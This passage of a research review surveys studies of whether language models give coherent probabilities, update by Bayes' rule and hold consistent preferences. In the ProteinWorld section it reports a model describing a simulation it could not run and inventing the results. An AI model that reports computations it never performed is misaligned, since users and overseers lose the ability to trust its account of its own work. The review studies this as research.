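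Andrews and Sarkar scored each set of 14 answers by the largest profit a gambler could guarantee per unit staked, using the linear program described earlier. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster that answered 0.5 to every question would score 0.25, because its probabilities for the four bins would sum to 2. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of that profit.

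The models' accuracy varied much less. Their average Brier scores per event were all between 0.197 and 0.216. This narrow range partly reflects how hard it is to predict tomorrow's stock returns. A forecaster that ignored the past returns and gave each bin a probability of 1/4 would be perfectly coherent, and its average Brier score would be 3/14, or about 0.214, whatever happened.

### What causes the incoherence?

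One possible cause is chance, since a model that draws its tokens at random can answer the same question differently each time. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) repeatedly asked models for the same probability and found that the answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale, as people's answers do. They suggested an explanation based on the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement in which people estimate a probability from a small sample of imagined cases and then adjust the result towards 1/2. Suppose someone's estimates are 0.4 for each of two parts and 0.8 for the whole. Moving each estimate a tenth of the way to 1/2 gives 0.41, 0.41 and 0.77, so the parts add up to more than the whole. In the stock example they add up to less, so this adjustment can't explain it.

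Andrews and Sarkar tested several possible causes of incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging five answers to each question reduced the incoherence only slightly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Randomness in the answers is therefore not the main cause for this model.

The model can give nearly coherent probabilities, and did so when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one query. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced the incoherence, but pairing it with a less closely related event increased it. So the improvement seems to come from seeing how the events are related, not from answering several questions at once. This doesn't prove that the model had coherent credences all along, because it may have estimated the four bins and calculated the other probabilities from them, which it couldn't do consistently across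 separate sessions.

A lack of information doesn't explain the results well either. Telling the model how many past returns fell into each bin reduced the incoherence, but naming the company increased it, and adding a news headline increased it further. Instructing the model to count the returns itself, start from those frequencies and then use its judgement made it much less coherent. Perhaps it counted or adjusted differently in each session, which would also explain why supplying the counts helped.

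Irrelevant remarks from the user had some of the largest effects, increasing incoherence up to tenfold. The largest increases came when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. Suppose such a remark pulls every answer towards 0.7. An event and its complement that would have received 0.3 and 0.7 might then receive 0.4 and 0.7. A change in a coherent belief about the stock would have moved the two answers in opposite directions.

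Andrews and Sarkar also found more incoherence when the questions had more logical connections. For the same number of questions, a more tightly linked set of events raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.001 for pairs of stocks and 0.002 for pairs of days. All these experiments used one model and one subject, so other models may respond differently.

### Reasoning through a hidden cause

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on a different requirement, the law of total probability. For the server, it says that

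P(alert) = P(faulty) × P(alert | faulty) + P(healthy) × P(alert | healthy).

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session. The model had to infer the hidden fact from records. For example, it used a news source's past reports to judge whether the source was careful. Potash then compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models.

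All seven models were nearly coherent on artificial problems that stated every number. The largest departures from coherence came on problems that described the evidence in words and asked about a claim made up of several connected parts. This suggests that much of the incoherence arises when a model has to form its own probabilities, and less in the final arithmetic.

Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while more of Gemini's persisted across all three. Averaging over wordings should therefore reduce GLM's gaps more than Gemini's, although Potash's estimates of the persistent part are imprecise.

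### Are coherent forecasts more accurate?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compared models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten consistency checks, using questions from prediction markets and news articles. Models that violated the checks more often tended to make less accurate forecasts, but the strength of the link depended on the check. For the rule that P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B), the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. On 58% of the market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke the negation rule at least as badly as a forecaster that gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation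 0.6.

Later studies found a similar link. Andrews and Sarkar report a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models, although some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. Potash found that a model's less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The link is partly a matter of logic, because if two ways of calculating the same probability give different results, at least one must be wrong.

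But incoherence itself may add very little to the error. In the stock example, moving each of the three probabilities by about 0.011 would make them coherent but lower their combined Brier score by less than 0.0004. The correlation across models probably arises mostly because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

In an experiment that supports this, Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts its forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts did better on the consistency checks the program used, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Incoherence can therefore help a user spot unreliable answers, but removing it won't necessarily make the answers more reliable.

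### Do separate sessions share one believer?

Two people can give an event different probabilities without either being irrational. Calling a model's answers from separate sessions incoherent assumes that the sessions are more like one person than several. They share the same weights but don't remember each other. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* distinguishes an agent of the model, which would persist across conversations, from an agent of the context, which exists only within one. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were nearly coherent when it was asked all 14 questions at once, which is some evidence that an agent of the context can be coherent even when the agent of the model is not.

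Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout a test, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. But differences in wording can make its answers incoherent even when the role is fixed. An ideal predictor of text adjusts its answers to the sort of author who is probably writing, and Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows how a gambler can profit from this. Suppose half the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, but those who assert it write 80% of the formal texts and only 20% of the informal ones. The ideal predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. Now consider a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A gambler can buy one at the informal price of $0.20, sell another at the formal price of $0.80, and make $0.60 whether or not the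 claim is true.

One might object that the predictor is right to treat style as evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy replies that the style a user chooses for a question is no evidence about whether the claim is true, which seems right for a system that people consult about facts. A company that relies on answers from many sessions will suffer from their inconsistencies whether or not a single believer produced them. But whether there is one believer matters a great deal if the aim is to find out what the model believes.

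### Do the numbers measure beliefs?

A model's stated probability may also differ from any credence inside the model. Economists can encourage people to report their credences honestly by paying them according to a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the payment and might not care about it. They suggest looking for beliefs in the network's internal activity, and propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief:

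- **Accuracy.** It is mostly correct on questions the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence.** It roughly obeys the rules of logic or probability and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to decide what to output.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. Earlier researchers trained a probe, a separate program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. It was right more than 80% of the time on one set of common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently found a feature that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because other features, such as whether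 most Westerners believe a sentence, can have much the same logical structure as truth.

If beliefs must be roughly coherent, a model's very incoherent answers might mean that its credences are irrational, or that the answers don't measure credences at all. Dragonevskiy found a clear case of bad measurement in a Russian-language test. The letter for one answer option was also the first token of the word for "true", so the program recording the answers reversed them. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by making claims only about the model's responses, which are what its users see.

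### Does sampling make coherence impossible?

Goldstein argues that language models can't be ideally rational because they choose the most likely answer to a question, or sample from the likely ones. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model divides its probability among three coherent sets of answers.

| Probability of this set | Answer for A | Answer for B | Answer for "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
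| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, it gives 30% for A and 40% for B, but only 30% for "A or B", because two of the sets agree on that last number and together have a probability of 0.6. If it samples, its answers can also change from one session to the next. A person who was unsure which set was right would average them and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent.

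The argument depends on how the model spreads its probability over possible answers. In Goldstein's general version, no single set of answers can have a probability of 1/2 or more. He thinks training favours this kind of uncertainty. But developers could reward a model for a low Brier score, which would make 21% the best answer for A. If the model learned to give that answer almost every time, and did the same for B and "A or B", the problem would disappear. The argument therefore shows that these ways of choosing an answer can make a language model incoherent, but not that every language model must be.

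It also explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B. If the model were sampling from rows like these, the averages of enough answers would be close to 21%, 25% and 46%. But averaging helped only slightly, and most of the answers didn't vary at all.

### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using the gambler's guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. Dragonevskiy goes further and proposes defining understanding by it, so that a model understands a set of words to a certain degree if a gambler who bets on small groups of related statements can't guarantee more than a certain profit. The groups must be small because checking coherence in general is as hard as the satisfiability problem.

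Dragonevskiy tested such a penalty on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The penalty applied when the model gave inconsistent probabilities to a statement and its negation, or to the same question asked in two formats. It almost eliminated the negation errors, but half the training runs failed. In some, the model gave every statement a probability near 0.5, and in others it became confident in answers that were consistent but largely unrelated to the truth.

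Adding a Brier penalty on statements with known answers made training more stable. The typical profit from a statement and its negation was 0.282 in the control runs, which had neither penalty, and 0.0015 in the runs with both. Accuracy on new factual questions was about the same in both groups. The Brier penalty alone didn't reduce the inconsistency between question formats, so the coherence penalty had its own effect. But with the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model ended with accuracy near chance. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that no outside experts have reviewed this work.

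Even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had looked almost perfectly coherent on the main measure, but it was close to certain about nearly everything, and probabilities near 0 or 1 make many consistency checks easy to pass. Dragonevskiy also notes that logical bets can't exploit a "coherent flat-earther". Under the definition, such a person would count as having understanding. That is reasonable in one sense, because someone can know what "round" means and still be wrong about the Earth. It is much less reasonable for a model that answers 0.5 to everything, which also passes the checks on negation and rephrasing. Checking more events would expose that model, but it wouldn't expose the forecaster that gives each of the four stock bins a probability of 1/4. Those probabilities reflect how the bins are related but no knowledge of the stock.

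Rewarding accuracy may also improve coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on forecasting questions with known outcomes. The model became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training didn't target consistency. This makes accuracy the better target when developers know the outcomes. A coherence penalty is most useful for questions that won't have an answer for years, such as how a stock will move on a certain day ten years from now. On such questions, Andrews and Sarkar measured GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence at about 0.008. But if training reduced that to zero, nobody could yet tell whether the forecasts had also become more accurate.

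## Do language models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

A model whose forecasts are coherent at one moment can still respond badly to new evidence. Suppose a language model gives a server fault a probability of 0.2, then raises it to 0.35 after reading that an alert fired. A researcher can check this change in three ways.

- **Self-agreement.** The researcher also asks how probable the alert is if the server is faulty and if it is healthy. If the model answers 0.9 and 0.3, its own numbers imply a posterior of 3/7, so 0.35 is too low.
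- **The martingale property.** The researcher looks at many cases and checks whether the model's credences change in a predictable direction. A Bayesian agent can't expect its own credence to rise or fall.
- **Agreement with an outside posterior.** The researcher states the prior and the likelihoods in the question, or builds a task that fixes them, and calculates the correct answer.

A model that reverses the alert's likelihoods can still pass the self-agreement test by becoming confident that the server is healthy. A model that ignores all evidence passes the martingale test. Agreement with an outside posterior shows that the model can get the right answer from the right numbers, but not that it can find those numbers itself.

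### How far do models move?

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the credences of models trained only to predict text are consistent with each other. They read these credences from token probabilities. In one example, the model completes the sentence "My favourite author is" after reading that the speaker prefers "social observers". Bayes' rule requires this evidence to change the model's log odds of Jane Austen against William Shakespeare by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

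Imran and colleagues calculated the required and actual changes for 6,460 combinations of a pair, a piece of evidence and an earlier conversation, in ten categories such as novelists. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between the required and actual changes, was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size.

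A correlation doesn't measure the size of a model's updates, so an agent that always changed its log odds by half the required amount would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also measured the slope, which should be 1 but was below 0.5 for the largest model in each of the five families. The largest Qwen model had a slope of 0.48. At that slope, a likelihood ratio of 3 has the effect of a ratio of about 1.7, and the engineer's credence in a fault would rise from 0.2 to only 0.30.

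It isn't clear why the models updated too little. Imran and colleagues suspect it is related to how improbable the evidence phrases were as text. Noise may also contribute, since random errors in the measured likelihood ratios would flatten the slope. The study included no models above 15 billion parameters and none with chat training, so the slopes may not apply to current assistants. But the trend with size is what we would expect if better text prediction brings better updating.

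### Predictable changes of mind

The martingale test needs no likelihoods, so researchers can use it even when nobody knows the right answer. In 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues applied it to language models learning from simple artificial data, such as sequences of coin flips. They found violations and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Under the martingale property, the model's probabilities should stay the same on average as the answers accumulate. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities instead drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. The drift shrank when the prompt included five answers that the model had produced independently. Training the model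 to make its early probabilities match its later ones reduced the drift further.

Less drift did not always mean better probabilities. On a test of commonsense questions, the model was right 78% of the time both when it was asked once and when it answered repeatedly after five independent answers. But its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its success rate, was higher in the repeated version (0.197) than when it was asked once (0.107). With the extra training, the calibration error fell to 0.067 and accuracy was 77%. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee good calibration. It also doesn't guarantee that the model distinguishes evidence from its own guesses. Those guesses add no information about the question, but a model that treated them as an expert's answers could still pass a test for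 the martingale property.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the test to written reasoning. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted the line

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant.

If the martingale property holds, M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 will on average move up by 0.06 more per step than one that starts at 0.2. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on whether to accept academic papers, and 0.103 for questions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference overall.

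He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment. Most of these changes came from the model's own reasoning, without new outside evidence, so conditionalization doesn't strictly apply. The martingale property still seems a fair requirement, because an agent that could predict where its thinking would lead could adopt that belief immediately.

However, a positive M could also come from starting credences that are too cautious. The martingale property concerns the changes an agent itself expects, while M measures the changes that actually happen. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to events that happen 90% of the time and 0.3 to events that happen 10% of the time. Good evidence will usually raise the first credence and lower the second, so M would be positive even if every update followed Bayes' rule. But in forecasting, the set-ups whose scores were further from zero also made less accurate forecasts.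 This fits entrenchment better, since a cautious model's updates would bring it closer to the truth.

### Identifying an invented protein

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models' answers with posteriors calculated outside the models. This comparison makes sense only if a model's answers form a probability distribution, so they first looked for Dutch books in 30 sets of forecasts. In separate conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. For almost every model and type of check, more than half of the sets contained an inconsistency.

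When the models answered related questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model. Filbry and colleagues counted every inconsistency, however small. They also treated a few questions as equivalent when they weren't quite, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The rates within one conversation are low enough for their main experiments, where the model sees the prior and all the evidence together.

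In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify one of eight invented proteins from the results of up to six experiments. Each world has new names and numbers, so the model can't have read about them in training. The prompt gives the prior and describes how eight hidden attributes vary within each type of protein. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly.

A smaller example with four proteins shows what the model must calculate. All four are equally likely at first, and an experiment finds that the "helix-torsion index" is −1.466. For each protein the index has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², so the likelihood of a result y is

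(1 / √(2πσ²)) × exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The likelihood of the result is about 0.354 for Xylocorein (mean −0.784, variance 0.430) and about 0.012 for Nebulase (mean 0.943, variance 0.808), so the likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is about 29. The result practically rules out the other two proteins, and the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.967.

Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It picked the right protein but responded as if the likelihood ratio were 1.8. When it wrote out its reasoning, it calculated each likelihood from the formula and gave the correct probabilities, 0.967 and 0.033.

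The full experiment had 40 runs, with each of the eight proteins as the right answer once in each of five worlds. Without written reasoning, all five models' answers diverged substantially from the correct posteriors after only a few experiments. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and with it their divergence was close to zero however many results they had seen. The remaining errors occurred when a model made an arithmetic mistake or ran out of tokens before it finished. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

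Poor updating also makes it harder to decide what to test next, because the most informative experiment depends on which proteins are still plausible. Filbry and colleagues used each model's beliefs to choose its experiments, and did the same with a Bayesian program. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein was more than 30 percentage points lower than the program's. Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout when it wrote out its reasoning.

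### When no formula exists

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes influence each other, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. To find a likelihood, the model must average over every possible combination of attributes, and no formula gives that average. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attributes for each protein and averages the probability of the observed result. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments in one example.

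| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini identified Monte Carlo simulation as the right method. It had no way to run a simulation, but it described one anyway and made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it replaced uncertain attributes with their averages. As a result, it gave two proteins a probability of zero, which no later evidence could correct under Bayes' rule. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and its answers were within 0.014 of the correct ones. With code, its divergence across all the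 hard problems was close to zero, and it identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program did.

Gemma 4 31B recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation instead of inventing results. But Gemini's answer shows that a model may name the right method in its written explanation without having carried it out, so a reader can't rely on such an explanation.

### Twenty Questions

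Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The game provides no likelihoods, so they instead tested whether a model's own estimates agree with each other. The model lists candidate animals and estimates the probability that each one fits all the answers so far. In separate queries, it estimates the probability of each individual answer for that animal. The product of these separate probabilities should match the first estimate. Both sets of numbers are then scaled to sum to 1.

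Without written reasoning, the models soon became inconsistent. Reasoning helped all three models that could use it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This result is weaker than the one in the simple version of ProteinWorld, where the number of experiments made no difference.

Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the test. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once we know the animal. Suppose the model gives a 0.7 probability that a platypus counts as an aquatic animal and, because of the same doubt, a 0.7 probability that the answer to "Does it live in water?" is yes. The product is 0.49, but the probability that both answers are yes is close to 0.7. If the model accounted for this connection, its estimate would correctly differ from the product.

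### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Developers can also try to correct a model's updating through training. Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate a Bayesian program that recommends flights. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what those models learned. In each of five rounds, a user picks one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a fixed weight between −1 and 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. The program starts with a prior over the weights, updates it after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

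The main comparison was between two copies of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other on the users' actual choices. On new examples, the first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model's agreement was close to chance, which is one in three.

This comparison favours the copy taught by the program. But that copy also seems to have learned something about the program's uncertainty. It tended to be less decisive when the program was (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30 for the copy trained on users' choices). When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. For the other copy, these figures were 48% and 26%.

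Tsvilodub and colleagues also used probes to estimate each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The copy trained on recommendations had beliefs closer to the program's. Transferring these beliefs into the copy trained on users' choices improved its recommendations, but they remained worse than the first copy's. The copy trained on users' choices therefore seems to have had worse beliefs and to have used them less well.

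Training on the program's recommendations works better than training on the user's actual choices, even though the recommendations are sometimes wrong. In the early rounds, the user's choice depends on weights that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, so to the learner it is partly noise. The program's recommendation depends only on its prior and on choices the learner can also see. With enough data, a model that learned to predict users' choices perfectly would also have to update like a Bayesian, so the recommendations probably just make this easier to learn from limited data. The method requires a program that can already calculate the posterior, so developers can use it directly only on problems they know how to model.

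### Calculating the posterior outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, leave the language model as it is and give the updating to a separate program. The program keeps a probability for each hidden state of the environment, and the language model sees only these probabilities when it chooses an action. Chattopadhayay and Halder base the design on four axioms:

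- **Recursive updating.** The agent's new internal state depends only on its old one, its latest action and its latest observation.
- **Sufficiency.** If two histories lead to the same internal state, they also give the same probabilities for the hidden state and the next observation.
- **Probability.** The internal state is a probability distribution over the hidden states.
- **Separation.** The agent's choice of action depends only on its internal state.

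They prove that the exact posterior satisfies the first three axioms, and that any internal state satisfying recursive updating and sufficiency contains enough information to recover that posterior. A program that stores the posterior itself must update it with the Bayes filter, which first allows for changes in the environment and then applies Bayes' rule to the observation. Suppose a healthy server has a 5% chance of failing each hour. After an hour, the engineer's credence of 0.2 in a fault rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. An alert then raises it to 0.49, compared with 0.43 if the server's condition could not change.

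This derivation doesn't give an independent reason to update by Bayes' rule, because the sufficiency axiom already refers to the probability of each hidden state given the history, which is what Bayes' rule calculates. The axioms also don't quite force the program to store the posterior. With two hidden states, a program that always swapped their probabilities would satisfy the first three axioms, because anyone who knew about the swap could recover the correct numbers.

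The design also assumes that someone knows how the hidden states change and how probable each observation is in each state. If the engineer enters the wrong alert rates, the program will calculate a precise but wrong posterior.

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the design with GPT-4o on a standard problem called Tiger. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and each sound the agent hears correctly indicates which one with probability 0.85. The agent loses 1 point for listening again, gains 10 for opening the safe door, and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. After two sounds that agree, the odds that this door is safe are about 32 to 1, and opening it has an expected value of about 6.7.

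When GPT-4o received only the latest sound, it opened a door immediately in all 40 trials and avoided the tiger in 32. It got the same results when it kept a summary of its beliefs in words. When it received the calculated posterior, it listened an average of 1.45 more times and avoided the tiger in 38 trials. Its average score rose from −12.0 to 3.1.

The theory predicts this change in behaviour, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 3.1 runs from −4.4 to 8.2. In another set of 25 trials with the same design, GPT-4o avoided the tiger in only 21 and its average score was −9.2. On a harder task, an attack on a simulated computer network with 64 possible hidden states, the confidence intervals for the three versions overlapped too much to show which was best.

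Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned comparisons with models that reason step by step or see the whole history, but dropped them to save money, so their experiment doesn't show whether hiding the history, as the separation axiom requires, helps. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that newer models may not need as much outside help. They retested BED-LLM, a method for Twenty Questions that asks the model only for the probability of single answers and does the remaining calculations outside it. Current reasoning models identified the animals about as often when the prompt told them to carry out the whole procedure themselves as they did with BED-LLM.

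An external program can still help by keeping one set of beliefs across many conversations, which models do badly on their own, and by letting people inspect those beliefs. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping such a record for both reasons.

### Who supplies the likelihoods?

Reasoning models can now calculate the right posterior in many problems where the likelihoods are given, especially if they can run code. But an engineer who reads a technician's report has to judge herself how much more probable that report would be if the server were faulty than if it were healthy. Suppose a model judges that a faulty server would trigger an alert with probability 0.9 and a healthy one with probability 0.6, when the second figure should be 0.3. It will use a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, and raise its credence that the server is faulty from 0.2 to 0.27 instead of 0.43. It passes the self-agreement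 test because it updates consistently with its own likelihoods. Running code or using an external program wouldn't help, because the calculation would start from the same wrong ratio.

None of these experiments shows how well models judge likelihoods in unfamiliar situations. Twenty Questions comes closest, but a language model also supplies the answers in that game, so the player's likelihoods only have to match a language model's opinions about animals, true or not. In the flight task, users follow an exact rule, and the models had many examples from which to learn what a choice reveals. Potash's results on single-moment coherence also give a reason to doubt that models judge unfamiliar likelihoods well, since models that were nearly coherent on problems with stated numbers did worse when the evidence was in words.

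Researchers could test this directly with an alert system with a long record of past incidents. They would give the model some of the incident reports without stating any alert rates, then ask for its likelihoods and its posterior after a new alert. Comparing its posterior with the one implied by its own likelihoods would measure how badly it combines evidence, and comparing its likelihoods with the rates in the full record would measure how badly it judges evidence. The results so far suggest that most of the error in reasoning models will be in judging the evidence.

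## Do language models' choices satisfy the preference axioms?

A model with accurate credences can still make bad choices, so researchers also test what models prefer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered directly, which often failed even basic tests. But some of the tests are easy, so passing those is weak evidence of consistent preferences.

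### What the four tests measure

Each question offers two options and accepts only "A", "B" or "Indifferent" as an answer.

- **Completeness.** The model chooses between, for example, $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It must give the same answer when the options swap places.
- **Transitivity.** The model compares three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death. Its answers must not run in a circle.
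- **Continuity.** The model chooses between a certain $20 and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, the model should switch only once.
- **Independence.** A model that prefers $30 to $20 must also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both lotteries otherwise pay $10.

The continuity and independence tests prompt the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction only has to compare averages, so a failure suggests bad arithmetic more than an unusual attitude to risk. The independence example is even easier because one lottery offers a larger prize at the same odds. An agent with the Allais preferences would also choose that lottery, even though those preferences violate independence. Lotteries like Allais's, with new numbers and no stated goal, would be a better test.

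A model's written reasoning doesn't always explain its answer. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI can't receive money, so it should answer "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30.

Tak and colleagues also tested for ambiguity aversion. Each model could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or from an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. But the prompt required them to pick one urn. An expected utility maximiser with a credence of 1/2 in red would be indifferent, so it could pick the known urn every time without being averse to ambiguity. Adding a dollar to the unknown urn's prize, and repeating the question with black as the winning colour, would distinguish ambiguity aversion from a habit of breaking ties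 in favour of the known urn.

The models failed more clearly when Tak and colleagues asked them for prices. Their average selling prices were lower than their average buying prices, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful and they avoid charging too much. Suppose a model would pay $8 for a mug and sell it for $6. A trader could repeatedly sell it the mug and buy it back, making $2 each time. People usually have the opposite bias, demanding more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy it. That bias prevents some worthwhile trades but doesn't create this money pump.

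### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew more ambitious conclusions from simpler questions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each event.

They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution. The probability of choosing x over y is then

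Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time.

The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and larger models had fewer cycles. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. These models also came closer than smaller ones to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

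### What happens when an option improves?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that utilities fitted to a fixed list of options may not predict choices between new ones. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, which gave 100 ladders of seven statements. Each model compared every statement with 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, 20 times per pair.

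A model that prefers a decent electric generator to a holiday should also prefer an excellent generator to that holiday. More generally, as the statement on the ladder improves, the model should choose it at least as often. The table shows how often this held at every step across the seven statements.

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
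| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Disagreement about which statements are better can't explain most of these failures. When GPT-5.4 with reasoning compared two statements from the same ladder, it chose the better one 99.4% of the time. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but not GLM-4.5. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

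The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A sequence fails Ajayi and colleagues' test if it drops at even one of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a drop, only about 61% of sequences would pass, close to the 59.5% average across all models and settings. Mazeika and colleagues' random sets of three outcomes probably involved few choices between similarly ranked options, so small errors would rarely have produced a cycle, whereas Ajayi and colleagues' ladders include many such choices by design. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a statement's position on its ladder helped predict new choices for about 95% of ladders. The models therefore have rough preferences, but these are not reliable enough to predict every choice between similar options.

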